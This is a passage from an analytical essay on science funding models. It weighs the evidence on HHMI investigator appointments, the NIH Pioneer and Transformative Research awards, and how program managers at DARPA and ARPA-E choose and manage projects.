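The survey also asked how much money professors would give up for more time. It showed them a grant lasting two to five years and asked what size of longer grant would be equally attractive. The answers fit a simple formula for the value of a grant, where A is the amount, D is the duration in years, and γ is the weight on money:

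value = A^γ × D^(1 − γ)

Myers and Tham estimate γ at about 0.8, which means the average professor values a 1% increase in a grant's money roughly four times as much as a 1% increase in its length. That professor would find $1 million over four years as attractive as $946,000 over five years or $841,000 over eight, and so would give up about a sixth of the money to double the grant's length.

Myers and Tham found that professors who were less averse to risk put more weight on money. A funder who offers longer but smaller grants to encourage risk may therefore appeal most to cautious researchers. Myers and Tham conclude that the terms of a grant affect who applies more than they affect what the winners do.

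That conclusion applies to the length and size of a single grant. The survey did not vary how a failed project would affect renewal, although tolerance of failure at renewal is the central promise of people-based funding. A ten-year grant with a harsh review at the end might make people more cautious than two five-year grants from a funder known to forgive failure. Professors also know they can apply elsewhere when a grant runs out, so one long grant may change their prospects less than one might expect from its length.

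### Testing for breakthroughs

None of these experiments followed the work long enough to show whether it produced better science. In the lemonade stand game, players can find the one best location within an hour, but in research there may be no better method to find, and recognizing one may take years. Even when a tolerant contract leads people to explore more, whether they discover more depends on how many good untried ideas are available.

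Measuring breakthroughs directly would take a very large trial. Suppose 2% of ordinary grants lead to a major discovery and more tolerant terms raise this by half, to 3%. A trial would need about 3,800 grants of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The median grant at the universities that Myers and Tham surveyed is $300,000 over three years, so the trial would require about $2.3 billion in grants. Myers and Tham considered a field experiment even for their narrower questions and decided it would cost too much.

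The extra cost would be much lower for an agency that was going to award the grants anyway. But the agency would have to assign the better terms at random and then track the scientists' work for a decade or more. Carson and colleagues suspect that a large trial of this kind, comparing ways to combine reviewers' scores, would be politically impossible. They mention that in 2023 Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan were running a smaller experiment with the Novo Nordisk Foundation on rules for choosing projects.

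## Comparisons of scientists funded as people with scientists funded by project

A game can show within an hour whether tolerant terms change how people behave, but research funders want to know how those terms affect scientific careers. Researchers have studied this by comparing scientists funded as people with similar scientists who relied on project grants. The best-known comparison concerns the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US charity that supports more than 250 scientists as "investigators".

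### How an HHMI appointment works

An HHMI investigator keeps a university post and laboratory but becomes an employee of the charity. HHMI pays the scientist's full salary, a research budget and a fee to the university for the laboratory space. In return, investigators must spend at least 75% of their working time on research. Appointments last seven years, and HHMI can renew them any number of times. They lasted five years until 2018, when HHMI appointed its first seven-year group and gave each investigator roughly $8 million, according to Harvard Medical School's *4 HMS Scientists Named HHMI Investigators*. The 26 scientists appointed in 2024 were given about $11 million each, according to GEN's *HHMI Names 26 New Investigators While Investing $300M in Their Work*.

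HHMI applicants describe a direction of research rather than a specific project. For its 2013 competition, HHMI asked for five papers and a summary of up to 3,000 words describing ongoing and planned work. It also required applicants to hold at least one national peer-reviewed grant, such as an R01, so everyone it considered had already won project funding.

At renewal, investigators again submit their five most significant papers, with a short statement of each one's impact. They also report on their mentoring and present their results and plans to a panel. Stern (2019) explains in *How HHMI Evaluates Science* that the outside experts on the panel only advise, and HHMI's leaders decide. They ignore how many papers the scientist has published, which journals published them, and how much grant money the scientist has raised. Under HHMI's *Immediate Access to Research*, in force since January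 2026, they treat the latest preprint of a paper as the official version, even if a journal has since published the paper.

This way of judging people tolerates a good deal of failure. Reviewers read only a scientist's five best papers, so a dead end takes time but does not count against the rest of the work. If they averaged everything the scientist had done, each dead end would lower the score.

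Reviewers also apply what HHMI calls the "deletion test". UC Davis' *HHMI Application Strategy Workshop* (2026), a summary of advice from HHMI-funded scientists, says reviewers consider whether the field would have answered the same questions on a similar timeline without the investigator. This is the counterfactual question from the first section, applied to a scientist instead of a grant.

Investigators who fail a review keep their salary and laboratory budget for two more years under HHMI's *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options*, so a new investigator can normally count on nine years of support even if the first review goes badly. The first review also used to be fairly lenient. Azoulay and colleagues found the second much more sensitive to performance.

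Investigators who have passed two reviews can ask to skip the next one and take a final five years instead. They must ask at least a year before the review and cannot change their minds. Passing the review would bring seven years and then at least the two-year phase-out, while failing would bring only the two years. For someone who cares only about years of support and has a probability p of passing, the review is the better choice when

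9p + 2(1 − p) > 5

This holds when p is above about 43%. HHMI has renewed more than 80% of its investigators, according to José Luis Ricón's blog Nintil, so the guaranteed five years should appeal mainly to people who expect to fail or want to wind down. The option lets HHMI part with them without relying on a bad review.

The terms differ from those of an R01 at almost every point:

| | HHMI appointment | R01 grant |
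|---|---|---|
| Employer | HHMI | Usually the scientist's university |
| What the applicant proposes | A broad program of research | A specified project |
| Length | Seven years (five before 2018) | One to five years |
| How the scientist renews | A review of five papers and future plans | A new application that competes with others |
| If renewal fails | Two more years of salary and laboratory budget | The grant ends, though the scientist can apply again |

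The two systems overlap. Ricón gives the example of Feng Zhang, an HHMI investigator since 2018, who won R01s in 2019 and 2020. Comparing HHMI with NIH therefore often means comparing scientists who have both kinds of support with scientists who have only one.

### The study of HHMI investigators

In a study published in its final form in 2011, Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 investigators whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995. They chose these early groups so that citations would have time to build up. Their main results come from comparing these investigators with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. A 2009 MIT News article on the study describes a second comparison group of 92 scientists with NIH MERIT awards, which extend support for highly promising projects.

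The prize winners were accomplished, but the scientists HHMI chose were more so. To make the groups more comparable, Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from factors such as career age, gender, degree, type of laboratory, NIH funding and the number of high-impact papers from the scientist's own laboratory. They gave more weight to prize winners whose records made an appointment likely, and very little to those who did not resemble HHMI investigators.

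They also compared changes over time (difference-in-differences). Suppose HHMI investigators published two top papers each in the years before their appointment and six in the same number of years afterwards, while the weighted prize winners went from one to 1.5. The investigators' output tripled and the prize winners' grew by half, so the estimated effect of the appointment is a doubling of output (3 ÷ 1.5). Comparing growth removes any fixed advantage that the investigators had at the start. But the estimate is valid only if both groups' output would have grown at the same rate without HHMI.

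The preferred estimates were large:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of an HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers in the top 1% by citations | 96% more |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's own least-cited earlier work | 35% more |

Azoulay and colleagues counted the papers identified by the last measure as flops. They adjusted this measure for each paper's age, since older papers have had longer to gather citations.

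They also looked for signs that investigators had moved into new areas, and the results fit Manso's model. After their appointments, HHMI investigators changed the keywords attached to their papers more than the prize winners did and used more novel ones. Without any adjustment, the overlap between earlier and later keywords was about 18% lower for investigators than for prize winners. A wider range of journals also cited the investigators' work.

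### How much of the difference is selection

Ricón thinks the result may be too good to be true. In a critique of the paper, he points out that before HHMI appointed them, investigators already had 2.28 times as many papers in the top 1% as the prize winners. By the end of the study, the ratio was 2.65. These totals understate any later change because they include the earlier papers, but most of the raw gap existed before the appointments. MIT News reported that investigators produced twice as many papers in the top 5%, but they already had 1.76 times as many before their appointments.

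Weighting is meant to correct for this gap, but it can only use facts in the data. HHMI's panels read the papers and met the candidates. Azoulay and colleagues interviewed senior HHMI administrators to learn what the panels looked for, and built those criteria into their model. Even so, Ricón notes, the model explained only about 16% of the variation in who got an appointment. He doubts that the rest was random. If it partly reflected promise that only the panels could see, some of the estimated effect is due to selection.

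Azoulay and colleagues reply that the two groups were well matched at the start on how novel their topics were and how widely other fields cited their work. They add that similar panels, sometimes with the same members, chose the prize winners earlier in their careers, so HHMI's judges were unlikely to be much better at spotting scientists about to try something new. These points make a large hidden difference in willingness to explore less likely. A hidden difference in talent is harder to rule out, because HHMI's judges saw several more years of each candidate's work.

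Those extra years matter because some scientists with excellent records have been lucky. Ricón compares them with fund managers who have beaten the market for five years. Skilled and lucky managers have similar records at first, but only the skilled ones continue to beat the market. If HHMI's panels were better than the statistical model at distinguishing skill from luck, the most heavily weighted prize winners would include more people who had been lucky than the HHMI group, and those people's results would later decline.

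The prize winners' output of top papers declined after the date of comparison, and Ricón says the paper does not explain why. Such a decline can greatly affect the estimate. If investigators went from 1.0 top papers a year to 1.2 while the comparison group fell from 1.0 to 0.6, difference-in-differences would give a 100% gain, although the investigators improved by only 20%.

The size of the effect also depends on the method. Without weighting, difference-in-differences gave a 43% increase in top papers, less than half the headline figure. Ricón writes that the paper describes the larger estimate as more vulnerable to trends that began before the appointments, but the paper says this of the smaller one. Weighting is supposed to make the groups' earlier trends more alike, which is a good reason to prefer it, but neither method can correct for a difference that only the panels could see.

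Azoulay and colleagues rely heavily on the flops to answer the objection that HHMI merely picked exceptional scientists. If it had, they argue, its investigators should not have published more work that fell below their own earlier standard. But the investigators also published 39% more papers in total, which alone would explain roughly the 35% increase in flops. On these figures, flops did not become a larger share of their work. A funder who picked unusually productive people could see the same pattern. The changes in keywords and citing journals are better evidence that investigators explored, although Ricón finds the results on the novelty of keywords weak. Those results were not statistically significant in the simpler analysis.

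Scientists already inclined to explore might also have sought HHMI funding for the freedom it offered. Azoulay and colleagues think this is unlikely for the scientists they studied, because universities nominated candidates and had very few places to fill. Ricón answers that universities knew what HHMI liked and could nominate accordingly. Self-selection is a stronger objection for later groups, since scientists were applying directly by 2013.

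### Money, prestige and a narrow elite

Even a perfect comparison group would not show which part of the HHMI appointment made the difference. Investigators got more time, more freedom and a more gradual end to funding if they were not renewed, but they also got more money. HHMI's money replaced some of their federal support, and their NIH funding went from 1.35 times that of the prize winners to 0.82 times. But Ricón puts HHMI's own support at about $1 million a year, so the extra resources were probably substantial. A funder that copied the forgiving reviews without the money could get a much smaller effect.

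Prestige is easier to rule out as the main cause. Other scientists may cite a paper because its author has just become an HHMI investigator. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014), in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, tested this by looking at papers that investigators had published before their appointments, whose quality could not have changed afterwards. Citations to these papers rose relative to similar papers by others, but the boost was small and brief. Prestige may still have helped laboratories recruit. HHMI laboratories trained about five times as many future winners of early-career prizes as the comparison laboratories, and Azoulay and colleagues suggest that adventurous students and postdoctoral researchers may have sought them out.

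If HHMI laboratories attracted trainees in this way, other laboratories would have lost some of their best people, so the effect on science as a whole would be smaller than the effect on HHMI's investigators.

It is also unclear how well the model would work for less exceptional scientists. According to Ricón, Azoulay has said that nobody knows how well it would scale. Ricón thinks that probably more scientists could use such support well than the 250 or so whom HHMI funds, so a moderate expansion might work. But giving 10,000 scientists the support that HHMI promised its 2024 group would cost almost $16 billion a year and require an enormous amount of expert reviewing.

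The contrast between HHMI and NIH funding has also changed. Azoulay and colleagues described the typical R01 cycle as three years, based on grants from 1960 to 2002. Ricón found that fewer than 10% of R01s ran for three years or less, even by 2011, when the study came out. HHMI has since lengthened its own terms, and competition for R01s has become much harsher, so the old estimate is a poor guide to the effect of switching from one to the other now.

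The study shows convincingly that HHMI could identify scientists who would go on to do outstanding work. It also provides reasonable evidence that the appointments helped them do more such work and try new topics. The 96% figure is much less reliable, because selection would mostly inflate it.

### The NIH Pioneer Award

NIH created its own version of person-based funding, the Director's Pioneer Award, in 2004. The award supports scientists for five years to pursue a new direction, and they must spend at least half their working time on it. Ricón puts the funding at about $700,000 a year. Ricón also reviews an evaluation that compared 35 scientists who won the award between 2004 and 2006 with several groups, including similar scientists on R01s, HHMI investigators and finalists who did not win.

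The finalists should be the most useful comparison because they applied for the same award and nearly won it. But they had slightly fewer citations than the winners before the award, so selection could still explain part of any later difference.

Ninety-four experts rated the impact and innovation of the scientists' best papers. They rated the Pioneers' work well above that of the similar R01 scientists, with the Pioneers' 25th percentile about equal to the R01 group's 75th. They rated the HHMI investigators' work slightly higher than the Pioneers'. The Pioneers' most-cited papers also did better than those of the finalists, whose results looked similar to the R01 group's.

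Pioneers published more than similar R01 scientists, but not more per dollar. With the same budget, NIH could have funded a portfolio of randomly chosen R01s that produced about twice as many papers. Most such portfolios would also have received more citations in total. The Pioneers' advantage was in their best work. The paper at the 90th percentile of their output had more citations than the 90th-percentile paper from a random portfolio. Ricón notes that the evaluators did not report this last comparison per dollar.

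A funder who values total output would therefore prefer the R01s, while one who thinks a few papers matter far more than the rest might prefer the Pioneer Award. The second funder would still want to know whether spending the same money on many more R01s would have produced more papers of that quality.

An earlier report gives some idea of how risky the Pioneer projects were. Six of 21 winners thought their project had failed, and seven had changed what they planned to study. Of the unsuccessful applicants the report followed up, about 80% pursued at least part of their idea anyway, and 24% pursued all of it, with other grants or no funding. Much of the research that NIH paid for would probably have happened in some form without the award. NIH's reviewers knew this could be a problem and turned down some excellent scientists partly because their ideas did not seem to need Pioneer money.

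### The Transformative Research Award

If Pioneers do better work than ordinary grantees, this could be because NIH funds them as people or because it asks for bold ideas. The NIH Director's Transformative Research Award, which began in 2009, helps separate these explanations because it funds projects, as an R01 does, but is meant for risky, untested work. Applicants describe the problem, their approach and what success could change, instead of giving a detailed experimental plan. They do not need preliminary data, and the budget has no fixed limit.

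At NIH's request, Tinkle, Han and colleagues (2021) compared the Transformative Research Award with the Pioneer Award and the R01 in *Evaluation of the Research Outputs from the 2010-2012 NIH Transformative Research Awards*. They surveyed the scientists, asked senior researchers to judge the work, and counted papers, citations and online attention.

| Measure | Transformative compared with Pioneer | Transformative compared with R01 |
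|---|---|---|
| Potential to transform a field, as judged in surveys | No significant difference | Higher in several areas, but from small samples |
| Papers per award | Similar | More |
| Citations per award | Fewer | More |
| Citations per paper | More | More |
| Online attention to papers | More | More |

The two citation results in the Pioneer column look contradictory because Tinkle and colleagues adjusted them for different factors. They adjusted both for whether one scientist or several led the work. They also adjusted the per-award result for cost, length and field, and the per-paper result for the paper's year and number of authors. Neither result is clearly the right one, so Tinkle and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about which program had more impact.

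The comparison offers little support for the idea that funding a person produces bolder work than funding a risky project. It does not show that the two are equally good, because the surveys were too small to detect anything but a large difference. If senior scientists would call 30% of one program's awards transformative and 50% of the other's, an evaluation would need about 93 awards of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. NIH made eight Pioneer awards and six Transformative Research awards in 2025 (NIH, 2025). At that rate, it would take almost 12 years to make 93 Pioneer awards and more than 15 to make 93 Transformative Research awards.

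The Transformative awards did better than R01s on every measure of papers and citations, even after adjustment for cost. In the Pioneer evaluation, the advantage in papers disappeared after the same adjustment. But NIH had selected the Transformative projects for their promise, and the adjustments did not account for how good the scientists or their ideas were beforehand. The better results may be due as much to the applicants as to the freedom NIH gave them.

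Timing is another weakness, because Tinkle and colleagues counted work from one year after each award began until one year after it ended, and they acknowledge that it can take a decade or more to know whether research has transformed a field. The senior scientists also disagreed about what "transformative" meant. Tinkle and colleagues suggested that NIH define the term more precisely and consider whether it needs three programs, since they found some transformative research in each.

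### Evidence from other countries and from funding gaps

The European Research Council (ERC) gives individual scientists large grants for ambitious projects, so its approach falls between funding people and funding projects. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan found that winning a grant had little effect on the novelty of senior scientists' work. They also found that applicants who had published highly novel work were less likely to win, mainly in the competition for early-career scientists. A panel that judges the person can therefore be as cautious as one that judges the project, because it may see an unconventional record as a warning sign.

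Scientists can also get flexible money without winning a competition. Many universities receive block funding, which they share among their staff for general research. Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018), in *Funding Model and Creativity in Science*, used a survey of scientists in Japan to compare research that relied on this money with research funded by competitive project grants. On average, the competitively funded work was more novel, but this was true only of higher-status researchers, such as senior scientists and men. Among junior and female researchers, the block-funded work was more novel.

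These are associations, and project grants may go to people who already have novel ideas. But the pattern fits the evidence on renewals, where the penalty for risk was larger for new investigators. It also suggests that HHMI may be giving freedom to the people who need it least, since its investigators are established scientists who could often win grants for unusual work anyway. A junior researcher with the same idea might have no other way to pursue it.

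Canada could have provided a much larger test. Its national health research agency ran Foundation Grants, which funded scientists' broad programs of work for seven years and took up about $100 million of the agency's $600 million a year. The agency later ended them over concerns that the money was going disproportionately to certain groups, fields and institutions. Ricón could find no analysis of whether the grants had led to better science.

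NIH also employs many scientists who do not need outside grants, but Ricón found no rigorous comparison of them with scientists at universities. NIH is now recruiting more of them through *Generation Discovery*, which aims to hire 100 early-career scientists over three years and offers them an escape from the "grant treadmill". Unless NIH also tracks the applicants who narrowly missed out, it will be hard to tell what effect not needing grants had on the scientists it hired.

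There is better causal evidence on what happens when support suddenly stops. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied laboratories that depended on a single R01 and waited more than 30 days for its renewal money. They used tax and employment records to compare staff in these laboratories with staff in similar laboratories whose funding continued without a break. The gap made staff three percentage points, or about 40%, more likely to have stopped working in the United States. Among those who stayed, people from the interrupted laboratories earned about 20% less, and trainees and other staff who were not professors lost the most.

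NIH eventually renewed these scientists' grants, so they had not failed a review. A laboratory that loses its only grant altogether presumably fares worse. HHMI's two-year phase-out protects junior staff from such a sudden loss, a benefit that is easy to miss in a study that counts only the lead scientist's papers.

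## Program managers who can stop projects: DARPA and ARPA-E

The manager of an ARPA-style program checks on each team every few months, whereas HHMI can leave an investigator alone for years. DARPA, the US defense research agency founded in 1958, made this approach famous. In 2007 Congress authorized an energy agency on the same model, the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which received its first funding in 2009. DARPA's successes are better known, but there is better evidence about ARPA-E, which asks outside experts to score proposals, lets its managers overrule them, and has given researchers access to its records.

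### How a program works

Each ARPA-E program starts with a program director, a technical expert on a renewable three-year term. A new director looks for an energy problem that other funders have neglected, sets a technical target and defends the plan to colleagues. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) reports that former program directors said the worst thing that could happen to a new idea was for nobody to challenge it.

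Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, give the example of BEEST, a 2010 program on batteries for electric cars. A lithium-ion battery system then typically cost between $800 and $1,200 per kilowatt-hour of storage. BEEST sought designs that would cost $250 or less per kilowatt-hour and store more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram, without specifying how to meet those targets.

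Applicants first send a short concept paper, and ARPA-E encourages some of them to write a full proposal. Outside experts score and comment on the full proposals, and applicants can reply to the criticism. The program manager then recommends which ones to fund, and the agency's director nearly always agrees.

The manager is choosing a set of projects, so the best choice may include proposals that would not have won on their own. BEEST spent $35 million on ten teams. Some worked on new anode materials, some on manufacturing and some on batteries without lithium. If five approaches each have a 30% chance of meeting a target, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

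1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

The real figure will be lower if the approaches share a weakness, such as needing a material that nobody can make cheaply.

Before work begins, each team negotiates its milestones and budget with ARPA-E. The agency mostly uses cooperative agreements, which require much more involvement from it than ordinary grants do. In its budget request for fiscal year 2014, ARPA-E listed detailed milestones, site visits, quarterly reports and terminations among its management tools. A manager can increase or cut a project's time or money, change its direction or end it.

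If a project works, another organization has to develop it further. DARPA can look for a user in the armed forces, which are also part of the Defense Department and buy equipment in large quantities. The Energy Department is not a major buyer of products such as car batteries, so ARPA-E usually has to interest private investors or companies. It gives its project teams commercial advice as well as technical supervision.

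### Failed projects and slow ones

An ARPA-style program tolerates honest negative results, but is much less tolerant of projects that keep missing milestones, even if the idea is good. According to *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* in Physics Today, a manager can quickly end a project that fails to progress. Such a program is therefore a poor fit for research that needs eight years to show any promise.

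ARPA-E's early projects lasted less than three years on average, so the agency offers little of the long time horizon that Manso's model favors. It can instead set a target that cautious work cannot meet. Unlike the profit threshold in the lemonade-stand experiment, BEEST's cost target could not be reached by only slightly improving the existing method.

Fixed terms are also meant to make managers bolder. Goldstein and Kearney point out that ARPA-E's managers cannot make a career at the agency, so they gain little there from a record of safe choices. Gerbi (2023), a former acting director of ARPA-E, adds in *Building a Culture of Risk Taking* that term limits remove competition for promotion, which lets colleagues criticize one another's plans frankly. Gerbi also thinks the agency's director has to keep managers from competing for program money. Under fixed terms, however, the manager who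 started a program may leave before it ends, and the successor may care more about a new one.

Researchers have no such built-in protection. Professors can fall back on their university salaries, but a start-up may have to lay people off.

In *Funding Breakthrough Research: Promises and Challenges of the "ARPA Model"* (2019), Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues consider two features essential to the model: managers with the authority to design programs, choose projects and actively manage them, and an agency flexible enough to allow this. They recommend the model for research that serves a practical mission, on young technologies, in fields where good ideas have trouble finding money or users.

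A technology's progress can be described as an S-curve, in which performance improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. The DARPA model suits the early part of the curve, when nobody knows which design will take off and it is often cheap to test several. Once a technology is improving quickly, companies have their own reasons to invest. The model also needs a goal that a manager can turn into milestones, which rules out much basic science. Britain's ARIA, which follows the same model, has an AI alignment program and faces the question of whether alignment has such goals.

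A manager's target can also exclude good ideas that fall outside it. ARPA-E has long run some open competitions for this reason, and on December 2, 2026 it launched another experiment, called FASTER. According to *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies* (Patel, 2026), the program aims to speed up decisions on exploratory research, develop scientific talent and find opportunities beyond the agency's established programs.

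### The ARPANET and Strategic Computing

DARPA's best-known success is the ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet developed. In 1966 Robert Taylor, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted researchers at different sites to share expensive computers. He got about $1 million from the agency's director after a short conversation and recruited Lawrence Roberts to manage the project. DARPA hired the engineering firm BBN to build the switching machines, and the network connected four sites by the end of 1969.

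The step from one network to an internet came later, when Robert Kahn, who joined DARPA in 1972, and Vinton Cerf designed rules that let separate networks exchange data. DARPA then paid teams at Stanford, BBN and University College London to build working versions on different hardware. In 1975 it transferred operation of the ARPANET to the Defense Communications Agency, an owner with an operational need for the network.

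ARPANET fit much of this model, with strong managers, a technical goal, several teams and a user. It differed in that one contractor, BBN, built the original switches, and DARPA's interest lasted far longer than a single program. Such a network could also have started elsewhere, since Paul Baran in the United States and Donald Davies in Britain had each worked out packet switching, the underlying method, before BBN built anything. Without DARPA, computer networks would probably have arrived anyway, though perhaps later and in a less open form.

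In 1983 the agency began a much larger effort, Strategic Computing, which was supposed to produce machine intelligence. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman tell its history in *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA spent about $1 billion over ten years on chips, computer designs and AI software at the same time. It promised three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles.

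The vehicle drove itself slowly along test roads, but shadows and changes in light disrupted its vision system. DARPA abandoned the vehicle project in the late 1980s and shifted its focus to high-performance computing. Strategic Computing did not come close to machine intelligence, but it produced useful work on parallel computers and funded early research on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University that continued for years.

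Strategic Computing ran into trouble partly because its pieces depended on one another. The vehicle needed better vision software, which needed faster computers, which needed better chips. If a project needs three components and each has a 70% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all three do is 0.7³, or about 34%. Each further component that Strategic Computing needed made it riskier, unlike in BEEST, where adding a competing battery design made the program safer.

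A manager can stop a weak team and rely on the others if they are trying different approaches to the same problem. But if each team supplies something the others need, stopping one can halt the whole program, and continuing to fund the weak team wastes money. Strategic Computing's record therefore illustrates the risk of using this model when teams depend on each other, and is less relevant to programs in which they compete.

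### How often DARPA's programs reach a user

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to find out how often DARPA's technologies reach users. In *Key Factors Drive Transition of Technologies* (2015), it examined 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. GAO concluded that DARPA had some success in getting technologies to users, but it could not calculate a reliable rate because DARPA defined and recorded these transfers inconsistently.

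GAO then examined ten programs in detail. It found that whether a technology reached a user depended most on demand from the military or industry and on a connection to research in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Working closely with likely users and meeting clearly defined technical goals also helped. Lasting interest is hard to reconcile with short programs and managers who leave after a few years. Its importance suggests that some of DARPA's successes come from a series of programs on the same subject, so judging each program by what it delivers at the end would miss much of its value.

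Histories of famous programs cannot show how often DARPA's programs succeed. At the pace GAO described, DARPA would complete 1,500 programs in fifty years. Twenty famous successes would be just over 1% of these, but a book about only those twenty would make success look normal. The true success rate could be much higher, since many useful technologies never become famous. Nobody can calculate it without a list of all the programs, including those the agency stopped.

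Such histories also make it hard to tell what caused the success. The ARPANET had gifted managers with a free hand, but so did Strategic Computing, which Kahn helped to plan. A comparison has to include programs, such as Strategic Computing, that had the same features and failed.

Success rates would still not show whether the money was well spent. Goldstein and Kearney note that people often justify DARPA's budget by pointing to its early support for work that led to the internet and the Global Positioning System. This is the argument for hits-based giving, and a funder can use it to excuse any number of failures while waiting for a hit.

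### How ARPA-E's managers choose projects

To study how ARPA-E's program managers use their freedom, Goldstein and Kearney analyzed 1,216 full proposals that the agency received between 2009 and 2015 for programs with a specific technical target. Each proposal had about three outside reviews, and ARPA-E selected 31% of the proposals. They also interviewed nine current and former technical staff.

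The researchers first worked out which proposals would have won on scores alone. BEEST selected nine of the 74 proposals in the data, so its hypothetical cutoff was the ninth-highest score. They called a project "promoted" if the manager had chosen it despite a score below the cutoff.

Goldstein and Kearney ranked proposals by average reviewer score and found that 55% of 165 completed projects had been "promoted", meaning that managers funded them even though their scores alone would not have qualified them. The share was 52% when they ranked proposals by lowest score and 47% when they used the highest. The managers did take reviewers' scores into account, since choosing without regard to them would have put the share at about 69%. But a conventional panel that followed the scores would have funded a very different set of projects.

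Managers also favored proposals that divided reviewers. Raising the average score by one standard deviation made selection about 17 percentage points more likely, and the same increase in reviewers' disagreement added about six points. In the survey by Carson and colleagues, biomedical scientists gave disagreement only about a tenth as much weight as the average score. The two studies measured disagreement slightly differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that ARPA-E's managers were less put off by divisive ideas than ordinary scientists would be.

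The managers seem to have looked for proposals that had at least one enthusiastic reviewer. Once Goldstein and Kearney controlled for a proposal's highest score, its lowest score had no detectable effect on whether the managers chose it. This result held when they excluded proposals with only one or two reviews, but the managers' more general preference for proposals that reviewers disagreed about was no longer statistically significant.

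Reviewers' opinions of an idea's technical merit and likely impact helped predict which projects were selected. Their opinions of the team's qualifications and management plan had little or no bearing on selection, which is almost the reverse of how HHMI chooses. This may be because a manager who will visit regularly can help a weak team or end its project, and so needs to rely less on the team's record.

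Goldstein and Kearney also searched the reviewers' comments for words that might predict selection. Proposals that reviewers called "creative" were more likely to be selected than others with the same average score. If one reviewer in three used the word, selection was an estimated 13 percentage points more likely. This is suggestive at best, because the researchers tested 15 words and the result would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing that many. Only 2% of reviews contained the word.

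The promoted projects did about as well as the others in the short term. Goldstein and Kearney checked whether each project had led to a paper, a patent application or a commercial step, such as private investment or a new company, controlling for program, type of organization and award size. Promotion based on average score made no significant difference to any of these results. Projects with a low minimum score were 14 percentage points less likely to produce a patent application, so a single harsh reviewer may sometimes have noticed a real problem.

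The estimates do not rule out large differences, however. For patent applications, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 points worse for promoted projects to 25 points better. The comparison also leaves out the high-scoring proposals that managers rejected. If managers choose well, they will have improved both groups by promoting promising projects with low scores and rejecting poor ones with high scores. To learn whether managers choose better than reviewers, someone would have to fund the rejected high-scoring proposals too.

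The records so far show that managers used their freedom to fund more divisive proposals, and that early results were not obviously worse. This matters to a funder who already wants a riskier portfolio but worries that relying on individual judgment will produce a worse one. The evidence does not show whether breakthroughs will follow.

### How managers change projects once they start

Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ’em*, used ARPA-E's internal data to study what managers do after an award. Managers often changed projects, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance.

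The 165 completed projects in the later paper give an idea of the overall effect:

| | Original plan | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 2.2 years | 2.7 years |
| Longest project | 3.0 years | 5.0 years |
| Average award | $2.14 million | $2.38 million |

ARPA-E's managers gave many teams more time, though the agency may have little patience for slow work in principle. The average project ran 23% longer than planned but cost only 11% more. These figures include projects that managers cut short, so those that got extra time must have gained more than half a year on average. The figures exclude projects that were still running at the end of 2015, some of which will have been late.

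This makes sense if managers treat a milestone as a reason to look closely at a project, not as an automatic test. A team may miss a deadline because its idea has failed or because a supplier delivered a furnace late. A manager who knows the project can end it in the first case and extend it in the second.

*Know when to fold 'em* also found that projects with a shortened timeline or reduced budget were less likely to generate short-term results than others of about the same final size. Managers may have correctly identified the weak projects, but stopping projects early could also cause part of the poor performance that appears to justify it. A team that expects three years of funding and loses it after 18 months may have spent that time preparing for experiments it never ran, while a team with an 18-month plan would have aimed to finish something.

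These results also do not show how much good it did to stop projects. That depends on what ARPA-E did with the money it saved and how the stopped projects would have turned out.

### Patents and papers

Anna Goldstein and Venkatesh Narayanamurti compared ARPA-E with the rest of the Energy Department in *Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy* (2018). The department's Office of Science mainly pays for basic research, and its applied offices develop particular technologies. ARPA-E was free to do both. Goldstein and Narayanamurti examined nearly 4,000 awards from fiscal years 2009 to 2015, mostly to companies and universities, and counted the papers and patents that acknowledged this funding.

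The odds that an award led to both a paper and a patent were at least five times as high at ARPA-E as for similar awards elsewhere in the Department of Energy. For example, if 2% of the other awards produced both, odds five times as high would mean that about 9% of ARPA-E's awards did. ARPA-E's greater output of inventions did not seem to come at the expense of scientific papers.

An earlier version of the analysis, which Goldstein prepared for the National Academies, adjusted for the size and length of each award, the type of recipient and the year. This makes the awards more alike in those respects, but ARPA-E sought out work between basic science and product development, which is more likely to yield both a paper and a patent, whoever funds it. The result is good evidence that ARPA-E found and supported the kind of research it wanted, but weaker evidence that active management made the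 research more productive.

### The start-ups of 2010

A patent is only a step toward a useful technology, so what became of the companies matters too. In *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) followed 25 start-ups that the agency funded in 2010 and compared them with 1,262 other US clean-technology companies, all founded between 2005 and 2010. These included start-ups that ARPA-E had rejected and some that had money from the Energy Department's renewable-energy office.

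The awardees differed from the other start-ups before they received funding. More than half had already raised venture capital, compared with 18% of the rejected start-ups, and more than half had already filed a patent. Nine of the 25 worked on energy storage, compared with only 6% of all the companies. Goldstein and colleagues adjusted for these differences and repeated the analysis on a smaller sample of 238 companies that were similar in field, age and whether they had earlier patents or investment.

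| Outcome after 2010 | ARPA-E awardees, compared with other similar start-ups | Rejected applicants, compared with other similar start-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed by 2014 | About twice as many | No clear difference |
| Venture capital raised by 2017 | No clear difference | Between a tenth and a quarter as much |
| Sale of the company or stock listing | No clear difference | Less likely |
| Still in business or sold by the end of 2019 | No clear difference | Less likely |

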